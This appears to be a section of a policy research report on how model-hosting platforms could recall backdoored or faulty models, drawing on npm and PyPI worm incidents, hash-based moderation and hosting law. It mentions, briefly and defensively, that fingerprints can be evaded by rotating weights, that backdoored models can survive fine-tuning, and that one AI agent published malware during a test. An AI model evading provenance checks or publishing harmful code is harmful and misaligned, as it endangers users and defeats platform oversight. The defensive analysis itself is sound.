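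None of these distances shows which model came first. The order is essential for a recall, because a fault passes to a model's descendants, not its ancestors. Upload dates are a clue, but someone can upload an old model late. *Witness Overlap* (2026) determines the order by using other models from the same family as reference points. When every model in three families was compressed to 8 bits, it got the direction right for all 37 parent–child links using every available reference model, and for 93–97% of comparisons using just one. It usually placed a merged model after the family's original model, but it could not identify which models had been merged.

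The tests are weaker against someone who wants to hide a model's origin. An uploader can defeat three of the four tests in modelDNA by rearranging or rotating the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers. Spanner is designed to ignore those changes, but Ritch did not test it against an adversary, and researchers have broken other fingerprints that seemed robust. Many uploaders don't want to hide the origin, though. People who strip a model's safeguards usually put the original's name in the title because it attracts users.

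### Recalling a faulty base model

Suppose someone finds a fault in a base model, such as a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, and the platform wants to warn everyone who built on it. If uploaders record each step of descent with probability 0.8, and the steps are independent, the platform can trace a model three steps down with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. Real records are much worse. With the 30% that Horwitz and colleagues give as an upper limit, the figure is 2.7%.

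If the platform also runs a weight test that finds 94% of the unrecorded links, as Spanner did with documented ones, the chance of finding each link rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.988.

| Steps below the faulty model | Records of 80% of links | Records of 30% of links | 80%, plus weight test | 30%, plus weight test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 9% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
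| 3 | 51% | 2.7% | 96.4% | 87.9% |

With the test, even poor records are enough to find most of the affected models. The 94% may be too high, since untagged models may be more likely to be heavily altered or disguised. Treating the tags as independent is also a simplification. A careful team probably records every step of its own work, so some long chains are easier to trace than the table suggests. But one missing tag on a popular model breaks the trace to everything people have built from it.

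The platform could instead compare every model directly with the faulty one, so a missing link in the middle would not matter. Ritch finds that the squares of small distances roughly add over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Three typical rounds, each producing a distance of 0.141, would therefore produce a total distance of about √3 × 0.141 ≈ 0.24, still far below the 1.57 between unrelated models.

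This would be affordable. Hugging Face had 441,895 text-generation models on November 23, 2026. Ritch estimates that computing would cost $30 for every 1,000 models with 8 billion weights. If the models averaged that size, the whole collection would cost about $13,000. The estimate leaves out download time, but the platform already stores the files.

False alarms are the larger problem. A false positive rate of 1% would put about 4,400 unrelated models on the recall list, and disabling them all would punish thousands of people who had nothing to do with the fault. The platform could instead flag only models with a distance below, say, 1.0. That would probably remove nearly all the false alarms, since unrelated models cluster tightly around 1.57, but it would also miss descendants that had been trained for a long time or made much narrower.

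A better use of the list is to decide which models to test for the fault itself. If investigators know a backdoor's trigger, they can try it on each listed model, which takes minutes, and disable only the models that respond. This also avoids disabling true descendants whose later training removed the fault. Models distilled from the faulty one would not be on the list because they share none of its weights. The platform would have to look for those by examining their outputs or wait for someone to report them.

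## What does the security of software package registries show?

The people who run package registries, which are public stores of reusable software, are used to handling recalls. The largest registry is npm, which GitHub runs for JavaScript, and PyPI serves Python. Registries are the closest precedent for model repositories because anyone can upload to them and users' tools download packages without a person checking them. One install command fetches a package and all its dependencies, and a package may include a script that runs during installation.

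Few people work on security at these registries. GitHub scans more than 30,000 packages a day on npm. PyPI was gaining over 900 new projects a day by mid-2026, according to *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026). PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, helped by volunteers and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

Some attackers publish a new package under a name that resembles a popular one, much as the makers of the fake Qwen2 models did. *CHASE* (2026) reports that PyPI had to suspend new uploads in March 2024 after a flood of such packages. Other attackers steal the credentials of someone who maintains a trusted package. Larson sees attacks moving toward credential theft, which makes sense because the victims already install the package.

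### How much malware gets in, and how long it stays

Counts of malicious packages are nearly useless for comparison. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 in 2025, about 90% of them on npm. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports 394,877 in the last three months of 2025 alone, mostly from one automated campaign.

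PyPI (2025) received over 2,000 malware reports that year and handled 66% of them within four hours, 92% within a day and the rest within four days. But these times don't include how long a package was available before somebody reported it. *CHASE* mentions a malicious package that stole login keys for Amazon's cloud and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

An infected version of a popular package can reach many users within hours. In 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish infected versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to AI models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then people and automated systems had downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times. For comparison, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes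 219 newly discovered malicious packages that had 39,420 downloads between them in three months, or about 180 each.

Outsiders find much of this malware. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. The detector found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, so more than half its flags were right. A scanner's flags would be right far less often on the GGUF repositories that Düzgün examined, mainly because malware was much rarer there. About one in 1,000 of the PyPI packages was malicious, compared with five of the 226,310 repositories. With the same false positive rate, roughly 0.08%, the detector would have raised about 180 false alarms to find those five.

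The base rate of malicious packages is even higher on npm, where hundreds are published each day. GitHub still has a person confirm each detection before acting, because a 1% false positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

### What each defence achieves

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024. ReversingLabs found 43% less malware there in 2025 than in 2024, though nobody has shown that the login rule was the reason. The rule's weakness is that automated systems publish with a token, which works without anyone confirming a login. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages, and in six of them the attacker had only a publishing token.

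Both registries therefore promote "trusted publishing", in which a project's registered build process publishes each release with a short-lived credential. The release can also carry provenance, a signed record of the source code and process that produced it. More than 50,000 PyPI projects use trusted publishing, but only 17% of uploads in 2025 included provenance.

Santos-Grueiro evaluated an optional rule in the installation tool pnpm that refuses any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule can work only if the earlier release had some evidence, which was true of 17.5% of 1,654 attacked npm packages. It would have caught at most 12% of the malicious versions and missed all 119 that attackers published through the projects' own trusted process. It also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had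 published one old security fix by hand. A model hosting platform would likewise block legitimate releases if it treated a missing signature as a sign of attack.

Quarantine lets a registry stop installations of a package while it investigates, without deleting the package. PyPI (2024) introduced it, and reports from trusted researchers can now trigger it automatically. Automatic quarantine of telnyx, a package that the LiteLLM attackers also infected, took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, longer than PyPI's staff took with LiteLLM. Two cases are weak evidence, but automation evidently doesn't help until enough trusted people have reported a package.

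Shared advisories mostly help with the clean-up after an attack. In November 2025, a worm infected packages from the software company PostHog, and the infected versions were available from 04:11 to 09:30 UTC, according to ilert. In the shared OSV record for one of them, Amazon's entry dates from 16:31 that day and Google's from just after midnight. A developer could use the record to check whether a machine had installed the package, but by then the worm could have spent hours stealing passwords from that machine.

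Waiting before installing new releases is the simplest measure and has the best evidence behind it. A "cooldown" setting makes an installation tool ignore any release younger than a chosen age. In the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied, the 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40, regardless of how the attacker got in. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026, according to GitHub's account of that year's defences.

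A cooldown also delays security fixes, so Dependabot exempts them. A more basic objection is that someone has to discover the malware while everyone else waits. Thirteen users reported the malware in LiteLLM, and they might have done so later if they had all been waiting too. But companies that scan every new release do not depend on users to find malware, and they quickly noticed the worst attack of 2026.

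### The Shai-Hulud worms

That attack descended from Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself). When a developer installed an infected npm package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and tokens and posted them in a public GitHub repository. If it found an npm token, it logged in as that developer, added itself to their other packages and published new versions, which could then infect anyone who installed them.

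GitHub learned of the worm on September 14, 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Two days later, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. On September 23, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, put the number above 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm.

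An altered version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared on November 24 and infected 796 packages with 20 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) dates the first infection to 03:16 UTC. The worm reached PostHog about 55 minutes later and Postman, which makes tools for software developers, about an hour after that.

According to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, an automated build at Postman installed an infected package at about 05:00 UTC because the project had no lock file, which fixes the exact version of everything a project installs. The worm took no more than 15 minutes to publish three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages. Postman's staff noticed three hours later and revoked the stolen token within half an hour. They withdrew 13 packages at 10:11, but npm's rules did not let them withdraw the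 other four because other public packages depended on them. npm's staff removed those four at 15:56. Chehab says the infected packages were available for about six hours, but by this timeline the last ones were available for nearly 11.

Removal did not end the harm either. An intruder with stolen credentials had been quietly watching an engineer's work at Trigger.dev, another software company, and began destroying things on the afternoon of November 25, the day after the outbreak. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can also keep stolen tokens for weeks or months and then use them to start a new campaign.

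ChainDrop was the largest of the later campaigns. It began with keyv, a data-storage library with more than 150 million weekly downloads. The times below come mainly from Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026) and Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026).

| August 4, 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker adds the worm to keyv's source code on GitHub |
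| 09:08 | A comment from the maintainer's account warns people not to publish |
| 09:35 | npm accepts the infected release |
| 10:17 | Someone posts an urgent public warning about a worm |
| 10:39 | Removals from npm begin |
| About 11:15 | keyv goes back to a clean version |
| 13:20 | The count reaches 444 packages and 2,212 versions |
| 18:10 | At least two infected packages are still available |

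The 09:08 comment is puzzling because the attacker controlled that account. Perhaps the real owner was still logged in. A written warning appeared 27 minutes before the release, which still went ahead.

Outside monitors reacted quickly. Elastic Security Labs received an automatic alert at 5:39 a.m. US Eastern time, apparently four minutes after npm accepted the release. The first removal came an hour later, and by then the worm was publishing through other people's accounts. Most of the delay came after detection, as it did at Hugging Face in July.

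*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) takes its install figure from the packages' normal traffic, so it measures exposure. Most of those installs would have fetched older, clean versions, and nobody seems to have published a count of infected machines.

ChainDrop also showed how an attacker can get around provenance. The attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account, changed the source code, and let the project's own trusted process build and publish it, so the infected keyv had genuine provenance. Likhith points out that provenance records which source code went into a release but "cannot prove the commit was authorized." To spread further, the worm looked for npm tokens that their owners had allowed to skip two-factor checks. The releases it published with them carried no provenance, so a rule like pnpm's could have stopped some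 of them.

Later that month, ten infected versions of another package again had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In September, npm's malware scanning missed four releases containing a form of the worm that researchers had already documented, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026), although recognising a known file should be a scanner's easiest task. In *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, Trent (2026) considers such attacks now ordinary.

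### Where packages and models differ

Likhith compared the infected release of keyv with the one before it. The attacker had added two files and changed a few lines of settings, but left the library's own files unchanged. The new code was heavily scrambled, but anyone could see that it was new, and analysts decoded it within a day by running it in a sandbox. Comparing a model's weights with those of its fine-tuned version doesn't produce a readable list of changes like this, though comparing the other files in a model repository does. A tool that showed users every changed chat template or script would have exposed the Mir2k account's switch as clearly as Likhith's comparison exposed the change to keyv.

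Recall is also easier for packages than for models. Automated builds install packages repeatedly, so once a registry removes a bad version, the next build gets a clean one. Developers can check a lock file to see whether they had the bad version, and can set it to an earlier one. CISA advised doing both in 2025, using versions released before September 16. Someone who has downloaded a model may never download it again, and would then keep the bad copy. Even package recalls are incomplete, since *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are sites that copy PyPI's contents.

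The difference is greater for anything built on the faulty item. When a maintainer repairs a package, the software that depends on it usually gets the repair at its next update. Repairing a base model does not fix models already fine-tuned from it, and each of their makers would have to repeat the training. A newly planted fault does not reach existing derivatives either, so a bad update to a base model would spread much more slowly than ChainDrop.

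People also agree far more about malicious code than about safety-stripped models. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 PyPI packages and flagged 144, of which human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. The other 31 were 25 harmless test uploads and six pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. Few cases are more disputed than these pranks. PyPI confirmed and removed all 219 packages reported in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*. Two reviewers could know every fact about a safety-stripped model and still disagree about whether to remove it. A faster reporting route would bring Hugging Face more complaints about such models but wouldn't settle whether to remove them.

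### What carries over to AI

Nearly all of the registries' experience applies to malicious files in model repositories, because malicious packages pose the same problem. Starting with version 12, npm doesn't run installation scripts unless the user approves them. Using Safetensors files and switching off the "trust_remote_code" setting similarly prevent a model repository's code from running automatically when a user loads the model. Hugging Face could also let reports from trusted security companies trigger a quarantine, which would have been useful against the fake Qwen2 repositories that kept reappearing under new accounts.

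A cooldown for models would have to be longer than one on npm, though. The fake Qwen2 model that opened a reverse shell stayed up for three to five days, so a one-day wait would have protected users only on the first day, while a seven-day wait would have protected them until the model was taken down. A seven-day wait would also use up about a sixth of the time that a typical open model attracts interest. Many businesses could accept that delay, but enthusiasts probably would not.

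Waiting helps against harmful models only if somebody tests them in the meantime. Hours can be enough for an infected package, because a scanner that runs it can usually detect it immediately reading passwords or contacting a strange address. A backdoored model may not do anything so obvious, and a thorough assessment can take weeks. Quarantine is more useful here, because a platform could suspend a suspicious model, test it and restore it if the suspicion was wrong. When a model is openly advertised as lacking safeguards, there is nothing to discover, and the experience of the registries doesn't help decide whether it should stay.

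The worms are the most informative about misbehaving agents because, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they used real people's credentials, worked faster than staff could respond and kept stolen data in public repositories. Several of npm's newer defences would limit an agent even if nobody recognised its code as malicious or worked out its motive. With "staged publishing", which npm has offered since May 2026, a new version does not go live until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. npm also makes an important account read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code. Measures like these could stop an agent that publishes malware by mistake, as Claude Mythos 5 did in a test, if it is using someone else's account and the owner is paying attention.

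Hugging Face could require human approval for changes to widely used repositories, where a bad version does the most damage. Requiring it for every upload would hardly be practical, because agents create so many of the site's new repositories. Revoking stolen tokens quickly would also help, but ChainDrop installed a watcher that ran more of the attacker's code when the victim revoked a stolen GitHub token. Likhith therefore advises removing the watcher before revoking the token.

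Blocking known signs of an attack is the defence least likely to work against agents. GitHub could use it against Shai-Hulud because the worm copied itself nearly unchanged from package to package. An agent can write different code for every upload, so a platform would do better to limit what each credential allows.

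## What does online content moderation show?

Social media companies have much more experience than package registries judging material that people disagree about. They also publish more about their mistakes, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it. They match uploads against known material, act on reports, run automated classifiers, and ban accounts or whole communities. Each method has a possible counterpart for models.

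### Matching uploads against known material

A platform can compare every upload with a list of hashes of material that someone has already judged harmful. Exact hashes would miss even a resized copy of a picture, so platforms also use perceptual hashes. As *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) explains, these are meant to stay the same when someone crops or rotates a picture or changes its file format. In practice they change a little, so software counts how many of the bits (ones and zeros) differ between two hashes:

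distance = differing bits / total bits.

Meta's perceptual hash, PDQ, has 256 bits. If the hash of a resized image differs from the original's in 20 bits, the distance between them is 20/256 ≈ 0.08. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that many ordinary edits keep an image within 0.1 of the original, while most pairs of different images are more than 0.3 apart. A platform can set its matching threshold between these values. In the paper's own tests, such hashes resisted deliberate evasion fairly well under realistic limits, though PDQ did much better than Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

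A match against a hash list is only as reliable as the list. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, trained staff look at every image of child sexual abuse before adding its hash to the list, and a second team checks their work. IWF's *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, when 54 member organisations subscribed to the list.

In the US, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) hired the content moderation company Concentrix to audit its list. Concentrix (2024) reviewed all 538,922 images and videos twice and found 59 exceptions, about one in 9,100, which NCMEC removed. Nine moderators did the work over eight weeks, spending 40–65% of their time reviewing. If they worked eight-hour days, they had about four to six seconds per review, although more than half the items were videos. The audit is therefore good evidence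 that the list contains few obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence about hard cases, such as images of older teenagers.

Terrorist material is harder to define. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a database of hashes contributed by its member companies. At the end of 2024 it held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). About three-quarters of the labels that describe behaviour were for glorifying terrorist acts, which leaves more room for judgement than child abuse does. Adding a hash does not automatically remove content, because each company applies its own rules to a match. But members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Some members also delete the original content after a set period, and nobody can then check whether the hash belongs in the database.

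StopNCII, a service for people whose intimate images someone has shared or might share, lets the person affected choose which images to submit. They create a hash of each image on their own device and never upload the image itself. *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, from SWGfL, the charity that runs the service, reports that the number of protected images nearly doubled in a year. Hashing on the device protects privacy very well, but nobody checks the image before platforms receive its hash, so someone could submit a politician's campaign photo. Platforms therefore have to check at least some matches, and the British regulator Ofcom published draft guidance in May 2026 on how many, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review* (2026).

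### What a list of models would need

GitHub and Anthropic joined GIFCT's terrorism scheme in 2025 (*Our Impact in 2025*, 2026), but the scheme's database was built for images, videos and PDFs. A similar list for models would first need agreement on what belongs on it. The child abuse lists have an unusual advantage here because an Interpol standard covers material that is illegal in all 196 member countries. Malicious model files come closest to that level of agreement. A list of models stripped of their safeguards would have to work more like GIFCT's, labelling each entry with the reason it was included and leaving each platform to decide what to do about it.

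Reviewers would also need far longer to check each entry, because they can judge most pictures in seconds but have to test a model. The organisation in charge would need to keep a copy of every listed model so that auditors could check it later, and this collection of the most dangerous models would be a valuable target for theft.

Platforms would also have to calculate hashes in the same way. Companies that share hashes of abuse videos found that their hash formats were incompatible. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google to make the formats work together. Models have the same problem, since saving identical weights as safetensors and as GGUF produces files with different hashes.

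The table shows how a list might handle common changes. The middle column assumes that platforms agree on a way to hash the weights separately from the rest of the file.

| What someone uploads | Exact hash of the file | Exact hash of the weights | Approximate comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed model under a new name | Match | Match | Match |
| The same model with a new chat template inside the file | No match | Match | Match |
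| A 4-bit copy | No match | No match | Match |
| A new model trained separately for the same purpose | No match | No match | No match |
| The unaltered original of a listed safety-stripped model | No match | No match | Probably a wrong match |

The last row gives the main reason perceptual hashing does not carry over well to models. In Ritch's tests, compressing a model to 4 bits changed its weights more than fine-tuning did. If safety-stripping changes the weights about as much as ordinary fine-tuning does, a threshold loose enough to catch 4-bit copies of a stripped model would also match the unaltered original and many harmless models made from it. Models with almost the same weights can behave very differently, whereas pictures that look almost the same usually do the same harm. An approximate match is therefore only a reason to test a model, as with a recall.

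Exact matching would still catch people who don't alter the files. Hugging Face could have used it at upload to recognise the renamed celebrity models from Civitai.

Companies can also share information about who is uploading. In a programme called Lantern, they exchange warnings about accounts, web addresses and behaviour patterns linked to child exploitation. These warnings contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions in 2025, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. Sharing information about uploaders might suit model repositories better than a list of files, because a few accounts make most of the copies of safety-stripped models.

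### Do reports from experts work better?

Platforms also rely on people to report harmful material, and many give selected organisations a separate channel. In late 2025, groups in the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) collected more than 2,000 cases of hate speech to test how platforms responded. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) found that reports from organisations with expert status often did no better than other reports, or seemed to do worse.

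| Platform | Removed after an ordinary user's report | Removed after a trusted partner's report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 62% | 67% |
| X | 53% | 53% |
| Facebook | 60% | 36% |
| Instagram | 39% | 17% |

digiQ, one of the network's groups, found nearly the opposite. In INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that experts reported through special channels, but Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' notices. INACH's totals leave out digiQ's data, and INACH warns that the results are hard to compare because its groups used several reporting routes. A fair test would randomly assign similar posts to be reported through one channel or the other.

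Expert groups are more clearly useful for filtering reports. The French organisation Point de Contact received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). The overall removal rate was 97%, but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent. It is usually impossible to tell from an image whether the people in it agreed to its being shared, which may explain some of the difference.

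A report also achieves little if the platform can't evaluate it. INACH's groups reported posts in Maltese and supplied translations, but platforms removed none of the posts. A moderator at Hugging Face has similar difficulty evaluating a complaint about an unlabelled model file. The most useful report would include a way to reproduce the problem, such as the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

### How often platforms are wrong

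In late 2025, Meta began publishing an estimate of its "precision", the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

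Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. However, people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and even a 0.05% error rate on 200 billion items would mean 100 million mistakes. The rate can also rise suddenly. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Precision doesn't measure how many harmful posts stay up, and a company can improve it just by removing less. After Meta relaxed its enforcement in early 2025, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, but violent content and harassment rose on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

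Wrongly removing even 0.1% of harmless files would be too much for a model repository, because malicious files are so rare that nearly all removals would be mistakes.

Users who appeal win much more often than one time in ten.

| Decisions reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| 165 million that users appealed to the platforms themselves, over two years | 30% |
| Nearly 600 removals that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed | 52% |
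| More than 2,100 refusals to remove a post, same body | 63% |
| Fewer than 150 account suspensions, same body | 35% |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The other rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that issues non-binding decisions on disputes under the DSA.

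These figures are consistent with Meta's, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and a tenth of the others do, there are 50 + 90 = 140 appeals. Reviewers who decided every appeal correctly would reverse 50 removals, or 36% of those appealed, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. A high reversal rate is therefore evidence that appeals are worth having, but it doesn't measure how often a platform errs.

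Appeals Centre Europe also issued 7,378 decisions in users' favour without seeing any content, because the platforms had not supplied it. Most of these decisions concerned suspended accounts. They are evidence that platforms cooperated poorly with the appeals process, but they don't show that the original moderation was wrong. To avoid the same failure, a model repository would have to keep copies of the models it removes. Appeals would also need to be faster, because the average case took 65 days and most open models attract interest for less time than that.

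The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision and the reason for it. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion entries from the eight largest social media platforms, covering eight months around the 2024 European elections. They found no meaningful change in moderation around the vote, and could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or their changes did not show up in the database. Some entries are hard to believe, such as X's reported delay of exactly zero between the publication of a post and action against it.

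The reasons platforms give for moderation decisions are often too vague to check. Most cite only a breach of the platform's terms, according to earlier research that *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) discusses. If Hugging Face published its removals with reasons this vague, outsiders could count the removals but could not work out why it took down one version of GLM-5.3 and left another up.

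### What happens after a ban

Researchers have studied bans mostly on Reddit and Twitter, and their results seem to conflict. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) builds on a study which found that the most active users posted drastically less after Reddit closed many communities at once in its "Great Ban". Difference-in-differences compares the change among users affected by a ban with the change among similar users who were not affected. A suitable comparison group is hard to find because few communities similar to the banned ones stayed open.

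Other studies follow people to their new sites. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared 15 million posts on Gettr, a smaller rival of Twitter, with 12 million tweets. Users whom Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr as users who still had accounts on both sites. This is weak evidence that bans backfire, because people with two accounts divide their time between them. The banned group was also small, at 454 accounts, and by design excluded anyone who gave up social media after the ban.

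Much of the conflict comes from the difference between averages and totals. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites, and found that posts per user increased. The total can still fall when this happens. For example, if 1,000 people each post 10 times a day, and after a ban only 300 of them move and post 20 times a day each, the average doubles but the daily total falls from 10,000 posts to 6,000.

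A ban can reduce the total amount of abuse but harden the most committed users, and those who move to another site may become more dangerous. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites research in which former members of r/The_Donald posted less on their new site but showed more toxicity and signs of radicalisation. *The Great Ban* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which overall activity fell but a minority of users got worse.

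A ban on a public figure is better judged by whether that person gets less attention online overall, and *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) finds that banned influencers do. Closing an entire site seems to achieve less. The same paper cites evidence that when Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, Parler's users did not reduce their overall use of fringe sites. *No Easy Way Out* cites research showing that after the site Voat shut down, about half of the QAnon conspiracy theory's followers there moved to another site.

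The most relevant finding for models is that bans reduce reach, but bans on models probably achieve less than bans on people. A banned influencer who moves to another platform has to rebuild an audience, whereas a copied model works as well as before for anyone who finds it. Speed matters in both cases. *No Easy Way Out* also cites evidence that Facebook's delayed removals had little effect because users had already finished engaging with the posts.

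### Pressure from governments and payment companies

Platforms remove some content in response to outside demands. Meta restricted more than 27 million items under local laws in the second half of 2025, down from 84.6 million in the same period of 2024. The drop was mainly due to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia. Meta publishes these totals and has improved the notices users receive when it removes content after a formal government report, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

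An informal government request leaves much less of a trace than a formal order. An official can point out a post and suggest that it breaks the platform's own rules. If the platform agrees, it may record the decision as an ordinary breach of its terms, the ground given for 99% of the decisions that platforms reported in the EU in the first half of 2025. The user then has no government order to challenge in court.

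Officials can also put pressure on a platform through the companies it depends on. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried adult listings. Both did so within days. Citing free speech, a federal appeals court later ordered Dart to stop pressuring them.

Payment companies may pressure a hosting site for their own reasons, as they did before Civitai banned models of real people. They can threaten the whole site's income without having to judge individual models, which gives the site a strong reason to remove anything doubtful, including models that people might use for satire. None of the error rates above counts removals made under this kind of pressure separately, so they cannot show whether those removals are more or less accurate than ordinary moderation.

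Private complaints can be abusive too. *Transparency Report Update* (2026), by WordPress.com's parent company Automattic, reports that bad actors continue to exploit the US copyright takedown system and increasingly use AI to do it. A developer could file similar complaints against a rival's model, and a repository with few moderators might find it easier to remove the model than to investigate.

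### Why models are harder to judge than posts

A post does harm when people see it. Moderators can look at what the audience would see, and the platform can count the post's views. Meta samples views to estimate what share are of violating content. For adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, the estimate was 0.07–0.08% of views in the second quarter of 2026. Such estimates are imperfect, but they give Meta some idea of whether its moderation is working.

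A model repository can count downloads but has no comparable way to estimate harm. One person may download an image-editing model to restore old photographs and another to make fake nudes of a classmate, and both downloads look the same. AI Forensics monitored requests on Hugging Face's Spaces and found that 6.7% of them targeted a minor, which nobody could have learned by inspecting the uploaded files.

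This also makes mistakes harder to correct. In December 2025 a Czech photographer appealed after Facebook removed an artistic nude. Appeals Centre Europe could see that the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required, and Meta restored the picture. A body reviewing a model's removal would have to run the model, choose which requests to try, and estimate how many people would use it for harm.

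## What does the law require of hosting platforms?

Some of the rules that apply to hosting platforms were written for content, such as photographs and posts, and others for products and tools. A model has features of both. Gorwa and Veale argued in 2024 that this left model marketplaces in a regulatory gap. The gap has since narrowed, mainly because of new rules on sexual images and on companies that train models.

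### Is a model content or a tool?

A language model can repeat some of its training text word for word. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, has memorised at least 1% of its training data, according to research that Gorwa and Veale cite. They compare memorised material to a compressed file. If anyone can extract an illegal picture from a compressed file, the law should treat the file like the picture, because otherwise people could freely exchange illegal material by compressing it. By the same reasoning, a platform could be liable for hosting a model that reproduces illegal material in response to a simple prompt.

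This reasoning is harder to apply when a model produces something that was not in its training data. The model might imitate a singer's voice, or combine facts from several websites into a profile of a private person. Copyright does not protect facts, but European data protection law covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is wrong. Since a platform rarely sees the training data, it may learn of the problem only after many people have used the model.

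Some British laws already treat a tool like the content it produces. The law on child abuse imagery covers "pseudo-photographs" (computer-made pictures that look like photographs) and data that can be converted into them. Counter-terrorism law covers information likely to be useful to someone preparing an attack. Gorwa and Veale think a language model able to paraphrase a terrorist manual would probably count as such information. On that reading, the law might cover most capable language models, so it would hardly help a platform decide which ones to remove.

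Gorwa and Veale's three ways of judging a model, by its maker's intent, its actual use or its possible uses, resemble three legal standards. A law can require proof of intent, require proof that someone knew about the harm, or impose strict liability, which requires neither. A law that requires intent would cover a LoRA trained on one actress to make sexual deepfakes, but not a general image model that can make the same pictures from a single photograph. Strict liability could cover both. Most of the laws below depend on the uploader's intent and the host's knowledge.

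### The European Union

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. A model repository fits this description well, so it must let anyone report illegal content and must give an uploader reasons when it removes or restricts something. Unless it is a very small company, it must also handle complaints about its decisions and take part in disputes before a certified outside body. According to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*, Hugging Face has promised EU users that it will take part in such disputes in good faith, but users elsewhere do not have this right.

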